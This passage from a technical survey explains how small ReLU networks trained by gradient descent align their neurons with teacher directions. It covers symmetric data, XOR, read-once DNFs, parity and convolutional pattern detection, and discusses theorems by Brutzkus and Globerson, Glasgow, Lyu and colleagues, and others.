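Now replace x by −x. The product (w*·x) x does not change, because both factors change sign. But the neuron is active on exactly one of x and −x, and the two are equally likely. The active half therefore supplies exactly half of the full average:

D(w) = ½ E[(w*·x) x] = ½ w*.

The pull on a neuron does not depend on the neuron's own direction, so it is the same for a neuron that points almost directly away from the teacher as for one that is nearly aligned with it. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards w*, and those with negative output weights turn towards −w*. Under gradient flow with balanced layers and ‖w*‖ = 1, a neuron that starts perpendicular to its target comes within 5 degrees of it by time 6.3, and one that starts 170 degrees away does so by time 11.1.

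The same calculation works for classification. If the label is the sign of w*·x, the product y x is again unchanged when x becomes −x, and the pull points along w* and has length 0.4. Leaky ReLU multiplies the pull by 1 + α.

The pull is equal for all neurons because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric, and it points along the teacher because the variance is the same in every direction. If the variances were 4 and 1 and w* were (1, 1), the pull would still be equal for all neurons, but it would point along (4, 1), 31 degrees from w*. The neurons would cluster first, and the clusters would have to turn towards the teacher later.

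With a finite training set, the pull also varies between activation patterns. The random error in D is roughly √(2d/n) times the length of D, so with 100 examples per dimension, D's direction is off by about 8 degrees. When examples are scarce, as with the perpendicular inputs of the previous section, the pull can differ greatly between neurons.

### From two neurons to any number

A common pull at the start does not guarantee that the neurons stay aligned as they grow or that training reaches a good fit. *When Both Layers Learn* settles both questions for the smallest possible student, which has one positive and one negative ReLU neuron, with both layers trained by gradient descent on Gaussian inputs.

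Even this student has infinitely many places to get stuck. Suppose both neurons point along w*, and the network computes

f(x) = σ(2w*·x) − σ(w*·x).

For inputs with w*·x > 0 this equals w*·x, so the error is zero. For all other inputs both neurons are inactive, so these inputs contribute nothing to the gradient. The gradient is therefore zero even though the network has fitted only half of the inputs, and the loss stays at half its value for zero output. The same happens if c + 1 and c replace the factors 2 and 1, for any positive c. The loss does not curve downwards in any direction at these points, so the usual arguments for escaping from saddle points do not apply.

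A small random start avoids them. If the two output weights have opposite signs, the neurons separate towards w* and −w* before they grow, and gradient descent then converges to the exact solution at a geometric rate. This requires only a constant multiple of d examples. In experiments with unrestricted random output weights, training got stuck only when both weights had the same sign, as they do in half of random starts. With ten neurons, all the output weights have the same sign in only 0.2 per cent of starts.

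With four or more neurons, zero loss no longer determines where the neurons point. *When Both Layers Learn* reports a run with four neurons in which none aligned with the teacher, although the positive neurons added up to w* and the negative ones to −w*. These experiments used a standard, fairly large initialisation by default, and the description of this run doesn't mention a smaller one.

Tsikouras and colleagues proved that a small enough initialisation aligns every neuron, at any width of at least two. SGD trains both layers of a plain ReLU network with the squared loss, a constant step size and no regularisation. Let ε be the desired accuracy and take ‖w*‖ = 1. The main conditions are:

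- The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and the labels have no noise.
- SGD draws one example at a time from a fixed training set, whose size is of order d/ε² up to logarithmic factors.
- Every product |a_j|‖w_j‖ starts at a size of order ε⁴/√m, where m is the number of neurons, and none of the starting lengths in either layer differ by more than 25 per cent.
- At least a quarter of the neurons have each output sign, and no neuron starts more than 120 degrees from the teacher direction that matches its sign.

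With high probability, every neuron then comes within an angle of order ε log(1/ε) of w* or −w*, and stays there until the network has fitted the teacher. At that time, its root-mean-square error over all Gaussian inputs, not just the training examples, is of order ε. The condition on angles is easy to meet in high dimensions. A third of random directions violate it in two dimensions, but fewer than one in a million do in 100 dimensions.

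The neurons stay aligned as they grow because the two groups hardly interact. Neurons near w* and neurons near −w* are active on almost opposite halves of the inputs, so each group fits its own half. In the run with 1,000 neurons, the largest angle stayed below 2.9 degrees from step 4,340 onward, while the loss did not fall below one millionth until step 6,440.

This is implicit bias in the strict sense, because SGD could stop at any exact fit. Clustering and low norm also coincide here, since Tsikouras and colleagues showed that SGD ends close to one of the aligned, balanced fits that have the lowest norm.

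The starting weights determine which one. For a positive neuron, let B_j = w*·w_j be the component of its weight vector along the teacher. While the output is negligible, a_j grows at a rate proportional to B_j, and B_j grows at a rate proportional to a_j, with the same constant of proportionality. Their sum therefore grows exponentially, at a rate common to all positive neurons, and their difference shrinks. Each neuron's final share of its group's output is proportional to the square of the starting value of a_j + B_j. Negative neurons follow the same rule with both signs reversed.

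Suppose a group has two neurons with equal, balanced starting weights, one at 60 degrees from the teacher and the other at 90 degrees. Their starting sums are in the ratio 1.5 to 1, so the first ends up with 69 per cent of the group's output. In 60 runs with 4, 16 or 64 neurons, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and observed shares was at least 0.948 at every width.

The theorem covers training only up to the time of fitting and does not show that the same run would converge if it continued. The cases of larger initialisations and more complex teachers remain open.

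### What symmetric data contribute

For classification, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, removed the assumption that neurons agree. They pointed out that Sarussi and colleagues' analysis doesn't explain why neurons would start to agree. They train both layers of a leaky ReLU student by gradient flow on the logistic loss, using symmetric, linearly separable data. Apart from some technical conditions, they assume only that the initialisation is small enough. The network then converges to the maximum-margin linear classifier with probability 1 − 2^(1−m) for m neurons, or 99.8 per cent for ten.

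They first showed that, on symmetric data, any network with the largest possible normalised margin is linear. Take any network f and form the average of f(x) and −f(−x). The average has at least the same margin on symmetric data, because both terms already reach that margin on every example. One can build it with the same weight norm by splitting each neuron into two opposite ones. The leaky ReLU terms then combine into

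σ(z) − σ(−z) = (1 + α) z,

so the averaged network is linear. A further step shows that the original network must have been linear too.

Training finds this solution in two stages. In the first stage, the neurons turn towards the average of y_i x_i or directly away from it, because pairing each x with −x makes the early pull the same for all of them, as in the Gaussian calculation. This average is generally not the maximum-margin direction. In the second stage, the neurons have formed two groups that each behave like a single neuron, and Lyu and colleagues proved that a network of two such neurons converges to the maximum-margin linear classifier. Even symmetric datasets can have KKT points with bent boundaries and smaller margins, but the small initialisation keeps training from converging to them.

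Adding a few examples can break this result. Lyu and colleagues take any linearly separable dataset with maximum-margin direction w*, now of length 1, and add three positive examples: Hw*, εw* + Kw⊥ and εw* − Kw⊥. Here w⊥ is a unit vector perpendicular to w*, H and K are large, and ε is small. Gradient flow from a small initialisation still converges to a straight boundary, but not the one with the largest margin.

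The far point Hw* dominates the gradient early in training, so all positive neurons turn towards w*. Negative neurons turn the opposite way, where the leaky slope reduces that point's effect on them, so they grow more slowly. The final network is equivalent to one positive neuron along w*. Its margin is very small because the other two added points lie almost on the decision boundary.

Suppose the original data are (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, and the last two added points are (0.1, 5) and (0.1, −5). With α = 0.5, a single neuron along (1, 0) has a normalised margin of 0.05, while two equal positive neurons turned 18 degrees to either side have a margin of about 0.23. Each of the two neurons responds strongly to one of these added points, and both still classify (−1, 0) correctly. Their boundary is bent, but they reach margin 1 with a much lower norm. Early alignment has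 again led to fewer directions but a higher norm, as it did in regression with correlated inputs.

Some asymmetric datasets do not have this problem. According to Lyu and colleagues, Phuong and Lampert (2021) studied data in which each vector y_i x_i would by itself be a correct linear classifier. They proved that gradient flow from a small initialisation brings plain ReLU networks of any width to the maximum margin, with a boundary that may be piecewise linear. Every KKT point in this setting has the largest possible margin, so training cannot end at one with a smaller margin. Frei and colleagues (2021) allowed any data distribution and proved that, at some point early in training, a leaky ReLU network trained on fresh examples has a test error competitive with that of the best linear classifier. Their result does not imply that the learned boundary is linear.

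Symmetric data can also make a ReLU student behave like a linear network. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, studied symmetric inputs with any odd target, one that changes sign when the input does. They assumed that each hidden neuron's input weight vector starts as its output weight times a shared unit vector, and that the positive and negative output weights have equal sums of squares. A network with small random initial weights approximately reaches this state by the end of early alignment. From this state, the network remains a linear function of its input throughout training and follows the same path as a linear network, but (1 + α)/2 times as fast, where α is the ReLU's slope for negative inputs. A plain ReLU network (α = 0) therefore learns at half the speed. It converges to the least-squares solution under the squared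 loss, and to the maximum-margin classifier under the logistic loss if the data are linearly separable. In simulations from small random weights, the weights of the two kinds of network differed by less than 0.3 per cent after rescaling.

Much of this simplicity comes from the architecture. Splitting each neuron into a linear part and a V-shaped part shows that a two-layer network without biases always computes

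f(x) = linear function + even function,

where an even function has the same value at x and −x. The only odd functions it can represent are therefore linear. If it fits the label y at x and −y at −x exactly, adding the two equations shows that the even part is zero at x, so the linear part fits the data alone. In classification, the linear part alone must likewise classify every example correctly. Training still determines what the even part does away from the data, where a small initialisation removes it, but on the training examples themselves the student had no other way to fit the labels.

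For this reason, Zhang and colleagues warn that adding mirror images to a dataset can make it impossible for a two-layer network without biases to learn. Take the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with label +1 and (1, 1) with label −1. No line through the origin separates the classes, but a network with four ReLU neurons can compute |p − q| − ½(p + q) for an input (p, q), which has the right sign at all three points. Adding the mirror images with opposite labels gives six points that no two-layer network without biases can classify correctly, whatever its width. With a third layer, networks without biases can represent some nonlinear odd functions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a deeper network learned a nonlinear rule from symmetric data that a two-layer network could not fit.

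## Boolean functions: XOR and read-once formulas

A linear teacher's label changes sign when the input does, but the XOR label stays the same because it depends only on whether two bits agree. With the bits written as +1 and −1, the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label +1, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label −1. No straight line separates the two classes, so a student has to learn several directions.

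Brutzkus and Globerson gave what they describe as the first proof that gradient descent learns XOR from these four inputs. Their student has k positive and k negative ReLU neurons without biases:

f(x) = σ(w_1·x) + … + σ(w_k·x) − σ(u_1·x) − … − σ(u_k·x).

Training minimises the hinge loss, summed over the four inputs, by changing only the hidden weights. With k = 2, the student can express XOR by pointing one neuron along each input, so any larger k gives it more neurons than it needs.

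### How a neuron reaches a diagonal

A positive neuron that is active on (1, 1) is also active on one of the two negatively labelled inputs, unless it lies exactly on the diagonal. If its first entry is larger, that input is (1, −1). A step of size η then adds η(1, 1) and subtracts η(1, −1), which leaves the first entry unchanged and raises the second by 2η. If the second entry is larger, the step raises the first by 2η. Each step therefore raises the smaller entry, so the neuron returns to the diagonal as it grows.

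The table follows one such neuron for k = 50 and η = 0.008. It assumes that exactly half of the positive neurons start on the (1, 1) side and half on the (−1, −1) side, and that the negative neurons are split equally too.

| Step | Weight vector | Angle to (1, 1) | y f(x) on each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.0001, −0.00004) | 67° | 0 |
| 1 | (0.0001, 0.0160) | 45° | 0 |
| 2 | (0.0161, 0.0160) | 0.3° | 0.8 |
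| 3 | (0.0161, 0.0320) | 18° | 0.8 |
| 4 | (0.0321, 0.0320) | 0.1° | 1.6 |

The output grows only every second step. After odd steps, half of the neurons with the opposite sign have overshot their own diagonal and cancel part of the output. After step 4, every input has y f(x) above 1, so the hinge loss is zero and training stops.

For k above 16, Brutzkus and Globerson proved that gradient descent reaches zero loss with probability at least 99.7 per cent. The step size can be at most c/k for some constant c below ½, and the standard deviation of the starting weights can be at most c/(16k^1.5). At the end, every positive neuron is within an angle of

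arccos((1 − 2c)/(1 + c))

of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the negative neurons are equally close to the other two inputs. This guarantee is tight only for small steps. It is 4.4 degrees for c = 0.001 but 82 degrees for c = 0.4, the value in the table.

The theorem also limits the number of steps to 16√k/(√k − 2), or 22 for k = 50. This bound cannot be right for very small steps, because it does not depend on the step size η. One step changes each neuron's response to an input by at most 2η, so it changes the output of 2k neurons by at most 4kη. With k = 50 and η = 0.0001, the output needs at least 50 steps to reach 1. Keeping the step size in the argument gives a bound that grows like 1/(kη) as η shrinks. The error in the bound does not affect convergence.

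### Enough neurons to cover every direction

A neuron's starting position determines which end of the diagonal it moves towards. Only the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) can change a positive neuron's component along that diagonal, since the other two inputs are perpendicular to the diagonal. Both lengthen the component, so the neuron never crosses to the other end.

With k = 2, the two positive neurons must therefore start on opposite sides, one active on (1, 1) and the other on (−1, −1). Each side is equally likely for each neuron, so this happens with probability ½. The same is true of the two negative neurons, so all four inputs are covered in ¼ of random starts, and training fails in the other ¾.

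Suppose both positive neurons start on the (1, 1) side. Then neither is active on (−1, −1), so neither is updated on that input, and the student's output there is zero or negative although the label is +1. Training ends at a local minimum where the student gets at least one of the four inputs wrong. Brutzkus and Globerson trained one network with k = 2, which got stuck in this way, and one with k = 50, which formed four clusters and fitted all the labels.

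They call the advantage of the wide network exploration: it has enough random starting neurons for some of them to lie on the right side of every direction that the solution needs. For general k, the probability that a side has no neuron is

1 − (1 − 2^(1−k))²,

which is 44 per cent for k = 3, 12 per cent for k = 5 and 0.4 per cent for k = 10. The theorem requires k above 16 because its proof uses a cruder count, in which each side has at least k/2 − 2√k neurons. This number is positive only when k exceeds 16.

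Extra neurons improve exploration by making it more likely that every direction is covered, and clustering keeps them from adding new directions to the final network. In two-bit XOR, these effects help only with fitting the labels, because the training set already contains every possible input. To study test error, Brutzkus and Globerson had to place XOR patterns inside longer inputs.

### XOR among many irrelevant bits

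XOR tests generalisation when the two relevant bits are hidden among many others. Glasgow (2023) studied this problem in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, using inputs of d random bits with label −x_1x_2, which is +1 when the first two bits differ. Training both layers of a ReLU network with SGD on the logistic loss brings the average loss over all inputs close to zero with a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. Kernel methods, including networks in the lazy regime, need on the order of d² examples.

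Early in training, the gradient pulls on the neurons much more weakly than with a linear teacher. Each input can be written as z + ξ, where z contains the two relevant bits and ξ the others. The input −z + ξ has the same label. If a neuron is active on both inputs or on neither, their contributions to its relevant weights cancel. A net contribution remains only if the neuron is active on exactly one of them, which requires |w·z| > |w·ξ|. This is rare at the start because the two relevant weights are only a small part of a random weight vector.

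Glasgow shows that the average pull on a neuron in each direction is proportional to the neuron's existing component in that direction. For a neuron with a positive output weight, the component along (1, −1) grows at a rate of about 0.4 times its own size, and the component along (1, 1) shrinks at the same rate. For a negative output weight, the (1, 1) component grows and the (1, −1) component shrinks. The useful component starts at about 1/√d of the neuron's length, so it takes roughly 1.25 ln d to become as large as the rest of the neuron, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. That is about 5.8 for d = 100 and 11.5 for d = 10,000. The formula becomes inaccurate towards the end of this phase, and the full proof treats that part separately.

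This also suggests why each batch needs about d examples. The initial pull is of order 1/√d, and averaging over m examples leaves a random error of order 1/√m in each coordinate. With far fewer than d examples, the error would hide the pull.

By the end of the first phase, at least a tenth of the neurons point mainly along each of the four relevant directions. Irrelevant bits may still dominate the remaining neurons, but those neurons become insignificant because training both layers makes the aligned ones grow exponentially. With fixed output weights, the aligned neurons would grow only linearly, and Glasgow's proof could not rule out the unaligned neurons growing as fast. Training also balances the four directions, because the inputs with the smallest margin have the largest effect on the gradient. In a network with the largest normalised margin, every neuron would lie exactly along one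 of the relevant directions, so clustering and low norm again lead to the same solution.

The width only has to exceed a power of log d. The sign of a neuron's small relevant component determines which of two opposite directions the neuron takes, so it doesn't need to start near its final direction in d dimensions.

Glasgow's theorem applies to training that draws new examples at every step, so it doesn't explain which perfect fit gradient descent finds on a fixed training set. For repeated training on one set, the standard proof technique would require about d² examples. Glasgow's proof also relies on binary inputs, and Glasgow leaves Gaussian inputs and single-example batches as open problems.

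### Read-once formulas

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, where each term is an AND of variables or their negations. It is read-once if no variable appears more than once. An example is

(x_1 AND x_2) OR (x_3 AND x_4),

with +1 for true and −1 for false. XOR is not a read-once DNF, because writing it as an OR of ANDs uses each variable twice.

Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, trained convex networks on such formulas with uniformly distributed inputs, meaning that every combination of bits is equally likely. Gradient methods converged to compact networks whose neurons aligned with the terms of the formula, although many other networks also have zero training error. To explain this, they studied the KKT points of the minimum-norm problem and proved two results:

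- A network that fits the data by memorising training points is not a KKT point, so gradient flow cannot converge to it.
- The globally optimal KKT points are exactly the networks aligned with the terms.

A small network illustrates the two results. Let its output f(x) be a sum of ReLU neurons minus 1, which is convex in x because each neuron is. For the example formula, one solution has one neuron per term, with weight vectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) and zero biases. Each neuron outputs 2 if its term is true and 0 otherwise, so f(x) is at least 1 on the positive inputs and −1 on the rest.

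A memorising solution has one neuron for each of the seven positive inputs, with a weight vector equal to that input and a bias of −2. On its own input, the neuron outputs 4 − 2 = 2. Changing one bit lowers the inner product to 2, so the output is 0 there and on all other inputs. Both networks reach margin 1 on all 16 inputs.

| Network | Neurons | Squared norm, including biases |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per term | 2 | 4 |
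| One neuron per positive input | 7 | 56 |

The table understates the difference because the memorising network has more neurons. With fixed output weights, splitting a neuron into copies can lower the total norm. Seven neurons, four for one term and three for the other, have a squared norm of only 1.17. The gap also widens with more variables. Ten variables in five pairs have 781 positive inputs, and memorising them in the same way gives a squared norm of 57,794, compared with 10 for one neuron per term.

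### Why memorising is not a stopping point

The memorising neuron for (1, 1, −1, −1) responds to the third and fourth bits, although the first two already make the formula true. Its weight vector is (1, 1, −1, −1) and its bias is −2. If the third weight changes from −1 to −1 + ε and the bias from −2 to −2 + ε, the two changes cancel on every input whose third bit is −1, including the neuron's own, so the output on those inputs stays the same.

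If the third bit is +1, the sum inside the ReLU rises by 2ε. This activates the neuron only on (1, 1, 1, −1), which has a positive label, so all the constraints still hold despite the extra output. The squared norm has fallen by about 6ε. No such first-order improvement is possible at a KKT point, so the memorising network is not a KKT point.

Low norm also forces a separate neuron for each term. An output of −1 or less on a negative input requires every neuron to be inactive there. This means no neuron can be active on both (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). These inputs are opposites, so the two sums inside the neuron's ReLU would add up to twice its bias, and the bias would have to be positive. A neuron with a positive bias is active on at least one of any two opposite inputs, including (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), which both have negative labels.

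A two-neuron network therefore needs one neuron for each of the two positive inputs. The neuron for (1, 1, −1, −1) must output at least 2 on that input and 0 when the first bit flips, so its first weight must be at least 1. Flipping the second bit gives the same requirement for the second weight. The lowest-norm neuron that meets both requirements has weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and zero bias, which is the term neuron.

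This argument uses only eight of the 16 inputs: the two positive ones, the four with a single true bit, and the opposite pair with negative labels. If those eight are the training set, the lowest-norm two-neuron network that fits them also classifies the other eight correctly. Two memorising neurons would also have zero training error, but they would misclassify five of the other eight.

Minimizing the norm doesn't recover the formula's terms if the training set is too small. Suppose the set contains only (1, 1, −1, −1) with label +1 and (−1, −1, −1, 1) with label −1. A single neuron (½, ½, −½, −½) reaches margin 1 with a squared norm of 1, half that of the term neuron (1, 1, 0, 0), but it mislabels (1, 1, 1, 1). Minimizing the norm can recover the formula only if the negative examples show which bits matter.

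The two theorems also do not guarantee that training finds the optimum. Gradient flow can stop at a KKT point that is not globally optimal, as Vardi and colleagues showed with two inputs, and there may be KKT points that neither memorise the data nor align with the terms. At some suboptimal points, the network still computes the formula correctly. For example, dividing ten neurons nine and one between the terms satisfies the KKT conditions of the example and gives a correct network, but with a squared norm of 2.2, against 0.8 for an equal division. The margin theorem also requires a homogeneous network, so with fixed output weights, training must also adjust the constant −1, which adds 1 to both norms in the table.

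### Correlation and harder formulas

With uniform inputs, each variable in a read-once DNF correlates with the label by itself. In the example, the formula is true for five of the eight inputs with x_1 = 1 but only two of the eight with x_1 = −1. The average of y x_1 is therefore 0.375, and the gradient can carry a signal about x_1 before any neuron represents its term. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proves that if a circuit is a tree of two-input gates and every gate's output correlates with the label, a method based on gradient descent learns the circuit exactly, with a number of examples polynomial in the input size. Without such correlations, gradient descent can fail.

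General DNFs with arbitrary input distributions are much harder to learn. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm learns all DNFs once the number of terms is allowed to grow, however slowly. A similar result holds for two-layer networks with a growing number of neurons.

Extra capacity can sometimes make a solution easier to find. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn three-term DNFs if its answer must also be a three-term DNF, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. Polynomial-time learning becomes possible if the answer can be a larger formula of another type, because the algorithm can start with all candidate parts and delete those that the examples contradict. An overparameterised student can similarly fit the target with a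 larger network than the target requires.

When a formula has many terms, neurons may no longer correspond one to one with its terms. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) trained networks with 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on DNFs with four variables per term, adding terms until the networks could no longer learn the formula accurately. The results supported a scheme called feature channel coding, in which a group of neurons computes each term and different groups overlap. Only about half of the neurons had positive output weights, so these networks, unlike those of Bronstein and colleagues, were not convex.

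### Parity

A parity function multiplies k chosen bits out of d, so XOR is the case k = 2. Its label has zero correlation with every smaller group of bits, and knowing all but one of the chosen bits gives no information about the label. Linear algebra can identify the chosen bits from little more than d noiseless examples, so the difficulty comes from learning with gradients, not from a lack of information.

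Glasgow describes a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that relates the number of examples SGD needs to the target's leap, which is roughly the largest number of new variables that training has to discover at once. For leap L, SGD would need about d examples if L is 1 or 2, and about d^(L−1) if L is larger. Kernel methods need about d^k examples, where k is the target's degree, the number of variables in its largest product. The table gives the orders of magnitude for d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

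| Target | Average of y x_1 | Leap | Examples for SGD (conjecture) | Examples for kernel methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x_1 AND x_2) OR (x_3 AND x_4) | 0.375 | 1 | 100 | 100 million |
| Parity of 2 bits | 0 | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Parity of 3 bits | 0 | 3 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Parity of 5 bits | 0 | 5 | 100 million | 10 billion |

Glasgow's theorem confirms the conjectured number for two bits. For larger k, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a lower bound of the same order, d^(k−1), for algorithms that learn only from approximate averages over the data. The existing proofs of bounds for neural networks rely on additional assumptions, such as noise in the gradient.

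Training on a parity can make progress long before the error falls. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) credits Barak and colleagues with finding that the initial gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits. Gradient descent gradually amplifies this difference during a long plateau in performance. The width needed does not depend on d, so learning the parity does not mainly require adding neurons to cover more directions.

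Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Initial Alignment between Neural Network and Target is Needed* that noisy gradient descent cannot learn a Boolean target in polynomial time unless the network has a noticeable alignment with it at initialisation. Changing the input distribution can give gradient descent a signal to learn from. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020), half of the inputs are uniform, and in the other half all the bits of the parity have the same value. If the parity has an odd number of bits, the label in this second half equals that value, so each of those bits correlates with the label.

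Gradient descent is therefore not guaranteed to find a compact solution when one exists. Parity is a read-once formula if XOR gates are allowed, and a ReLU network whose size is proportional to the number of bits can compute it. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that ReLU networks of this size can express some functions that gradient descent on the full data cannot learn in polynomially many steps. The theorem concerns the worst target, so most targets may still be easy to learn, and its definition of gradient descent excludes SGD.

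Gradient descent also appears to prefer lower-degree functions, a preference that neither the weight norm nor clustering measures directly. Suppose the teacher is the parity x_1x_2x_3, but x_3 is always 1 in the training data. The lower-degree function x_1x_2 also fits every example, so this preference leads to the wrong function, with errors on the half of all inputs where x_3 is −1. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) hypothesised this tendency in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* and derived the resulting test error for linear models. Their experiments with fully connected networks and Transformers supported the hypothesis.

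## Convolutional networks that detect patterns

Brutzkus and Globerson extended two-bit XOR to a problem where a student can fit its training set and still fail on new inputs. In their XOR detection task, an input is a list of d patterns, each made of two bits written as +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the list contains at least one positive pattern, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and −1 if every pattern is negative, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). With d = 1, the task is ordinary XOR.

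The student is a convolutional network with k positive filters w_i and k negative filters u_i, each a vector of two weights. It applies every filter to all d patterns and keeps only the filter's largest response, a step called max-pooling:

f(x) = sum over i of [max_j σ(w_i·x_j) − max_j σ(u_i·x_j)],

where x_j is the j-th pattern and σ is the ReLU. The output weights stay fixed at +1 and −1, so training changes only the filters.

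Two filters of each sign (k = 2) can compute the rule. One solution has positive filters (3, 3) and (−3, −3) and negative filters (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A positive filter outputs 6 when its pattern occurs, while the two negative filters together never output more than 4. The positive output must be larger because a positive input can also contain negative patterns. No network with k = 1 can compute the rule, and any k above 2 gives the student more filters than the teacher needs.

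Training minimises a hinge loss with different targets for the two classes. The loss is max(0, γ − f(x)) for a positive example and max(0, 1 + f(x)) for a negative one, averaged within each class. Usually γ = 1, but the main theorem requires γ to be at least 8.

### Training examples that hide part of the rule

Brutzkus and Globerson call a positive input diverse if it contains all four patterns, and a negative input diverse if it contains both negative patterns. Because max-pooling is unaffected by where or how often a pattern occurs, the network gives the same output, and the same gradient, for all diverse inputs of one class. Training on a thousand diverse examples is therefore equivalent to training on one from each class.

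A network needs to detect only one positive and one negative pattern to fit such a training set. Suppose both positive filters are (3, 3) and both negative filters are (1, −1). The output is 8 on every diverse positive input and −4 on every diverse negative one, so the loss is zero even with γ = 8. But the network misclassifies an input made of (−1, −1) and (1, −1), whose label is +1, because the output is again −4. On an input that repeats (−1, 1), the output is 0, so the network does not classify it as negative.

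Diverse inputs are common when inputs are long. If all positive inputs are equally likely, 78 per cent of them are diverse for d = 10 and 98.7 per cent for d = 20. Negative inputs are diverse even more often, because they need only two patterns.

### How the filters move

Suppose every training example is diverse. While both classes still have a positive loss, each step of size η adds to a positive filter η times the pattern that it matches best among all four. The step also subtracts η times the negative pattern that the filter matches best. For a negative filter, the two signs are reversed. The starting direction of a filter then determines what happens to it:

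| Filter | Best match at the start | While both classes have a loss | While only negative examples have a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | A positive pattern | Grows along that pattern | Shifts slightly sideways |
| Positive | A negative pattern | Stays still, because the two updates cancel | Stays near zero |
| Negative | A negative pattern | Stays still, because the two updates cancel | Grows along that pattern |
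| Negative | A positive pattern | Turns to a negative pattern in one step, then stays still | Grows along that negative pattern |

About half of the positive filters grow first, until the output on positive examples reaches γ. The output on negative examples is still close to zero, so only the negative examples have a loss, and the negative filters start to grow. This also lowers the output on positive examples, which contain the negative patterns too. The positive filters then grow a little more, and the two kinds of update alternate until both classes reach their targets.

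With small steps, the negative filters end up contributing about −1 and the positive filters about γ + 1 on a diverse positive example. Now consider an input that contains both negative patterns but only one positive pattern. If a share s of the growing positive filters detects that pattern, the output is about

s(γ + 1) − 1.

The network classifies this input correctly only if s is greater than 1/(γ + 1). With γ = 1, each positive pattern would need more than half of the growing filters, which is impossible. With γ = 8, each needs more than one ninth. In an experiment by Brutzkus and Globerson, γ = 5 gave a lower test error than γ = 1.

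One experiment compared a small network (k = 2) with a large one (k = 100) on six positive and six negative examples, all diverse. Both networks reached zero training error, but only the large one learned the rule. Its filters covered all four patterns at the start and then clustered around them, while the small network's filters missed some of the patterns. The result was the same on another training set that included a non-diverse negative example.

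### What the theorems guarantee

Brutzkus and Globerson proved that when k is at least 120 and γ is at least 8, training on diverse examples recovers the rule for every possible input with probability about 0.995. The result requires a step size of c/k, with c at most 1/410, and starting weights with a standard deviation of at most c/(16k^1.5), or about one ten-millionth for k = 120.

The bound on the number of steps is about 104,000 for γ = 8 and c = 1/410. Following the updates in the table gives about 3,900 steps, so the bound is loose. For fixed c, the bound does not depend on k.

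The theorem also guarantees that every positive filter that starts closest to a positive pattern ends within an angle of

arccos((γ − 1 − 2c)/(γ − 1 + c))

of that pattern. This is 2.6 degrees for γ = 8 and c = 1/410. At that angle, a filter's response to a negative pattern is less than 5 per cent of its response to its own pattern, so clustering also prevents false detections. Brutzkus and Globerson prove no such final angle for the other filters, which make up about three quarters of the network.

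The minimum of 120 comes from a cautious estimate of how unevenly the filters may divide between the patterns. The proof allows one positive pattern to have only k/4 − 2√k filters and the other as many as k/4 + 2√k. For k = 120, the smaller group would be 13.5 per cent of the growing positive filters, just above the one ninth needed when γ = 8. Random starts rarely divide the filters so unevenly. In the limit of very small steps, a network with k = 10 would recover the rule in about 89 per cent of starts.

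For k = 2, there are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome with k = 2 | Probability, apart from a negligible correction |
|---|---|
| Training cannot fit the examples | 12/48 |
| Zero training error, but the wrong rule | at least 33/48 |
| Zero training error and the right rule | at most 3/48 |

In a quarter of starts, neither positive filter is closest to a positive pattern. Training then fails because no positive filter ever responds more strongly to positive examples than to negative ones. In the other three quarters, training reaches zero loss, but the network recovers the rule only if the two positive filters cover different positive patterns (probability 1/6 in these cases) and the two negative filters end on different negative patterns (probability 1/2). The network therefore learns the wrong rule in 11/12 of the cases where it fits the data, which is 3/4 × 11/12 = 33/48 of all starts.

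Larger networks also have an advantage when some training examples are not diverse. Brutzkus and Globerson drew 12 training examples at random, six from each class, from a distribution in which half of the positive inputs and 90 per cent of the negative inputs were diverse. Fewer than 1 per cent of such training sets are entirely diverse. They trained networks with between 4 and 200 filters in total, 100 times for each size. Training error reached zero in 62 runs with 4 filters, 79 with 6 and 94 with 8. Test error fell as the number of filters rose, even among the runs that reached zero training error, so the advantage of larger networks was not only that they fit the training data more reliably.

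### How many examples the larger network saves

The sample complexity of a training method is the number of examples it needs to bring the test error down to ε or less with probability at least 1 − δ. A network with k of at least 120 needs only two examples, provided that both are diverse and one comes from each class. The theorem for k = 2 gives a lower bound. Let p₊ and p₋ be the shares of positive and negative inputs that are diverse. A training set with m examples from each class is entirely diverse with probability (p₊p₋)^m, and the small network then learns the wrong rule with probability at least 33/48. It therefore fails with probability at least

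(33/48)(p₊p₋)^m,

and m must be large enough to bring this below δ.

In both of Brutzkus and Globerson's numerical cases, half of the inputs are positive, and the kinds of input that a small network may get wrong make up equal shares of the non-diverse inputs.

| Diverse share of each class | δ | Target test error ε | Examples needed, k ≥ 120 | Examples needed, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.05 | below 0.5% | at most 2 | at least 129 |
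| 92% | 0.16 | below 2% | at most 2 | at least 17 |

The gap is large only when predictions must be very accurate. When 98 per cent of inputs are diverse, any network that fits one diverse example of each class also classifies all other diverse inputs correctly, so its test error cannot exceed 2 per cent. The small network needs the extra examples to correct errors on the rare inputs that are not diverse.

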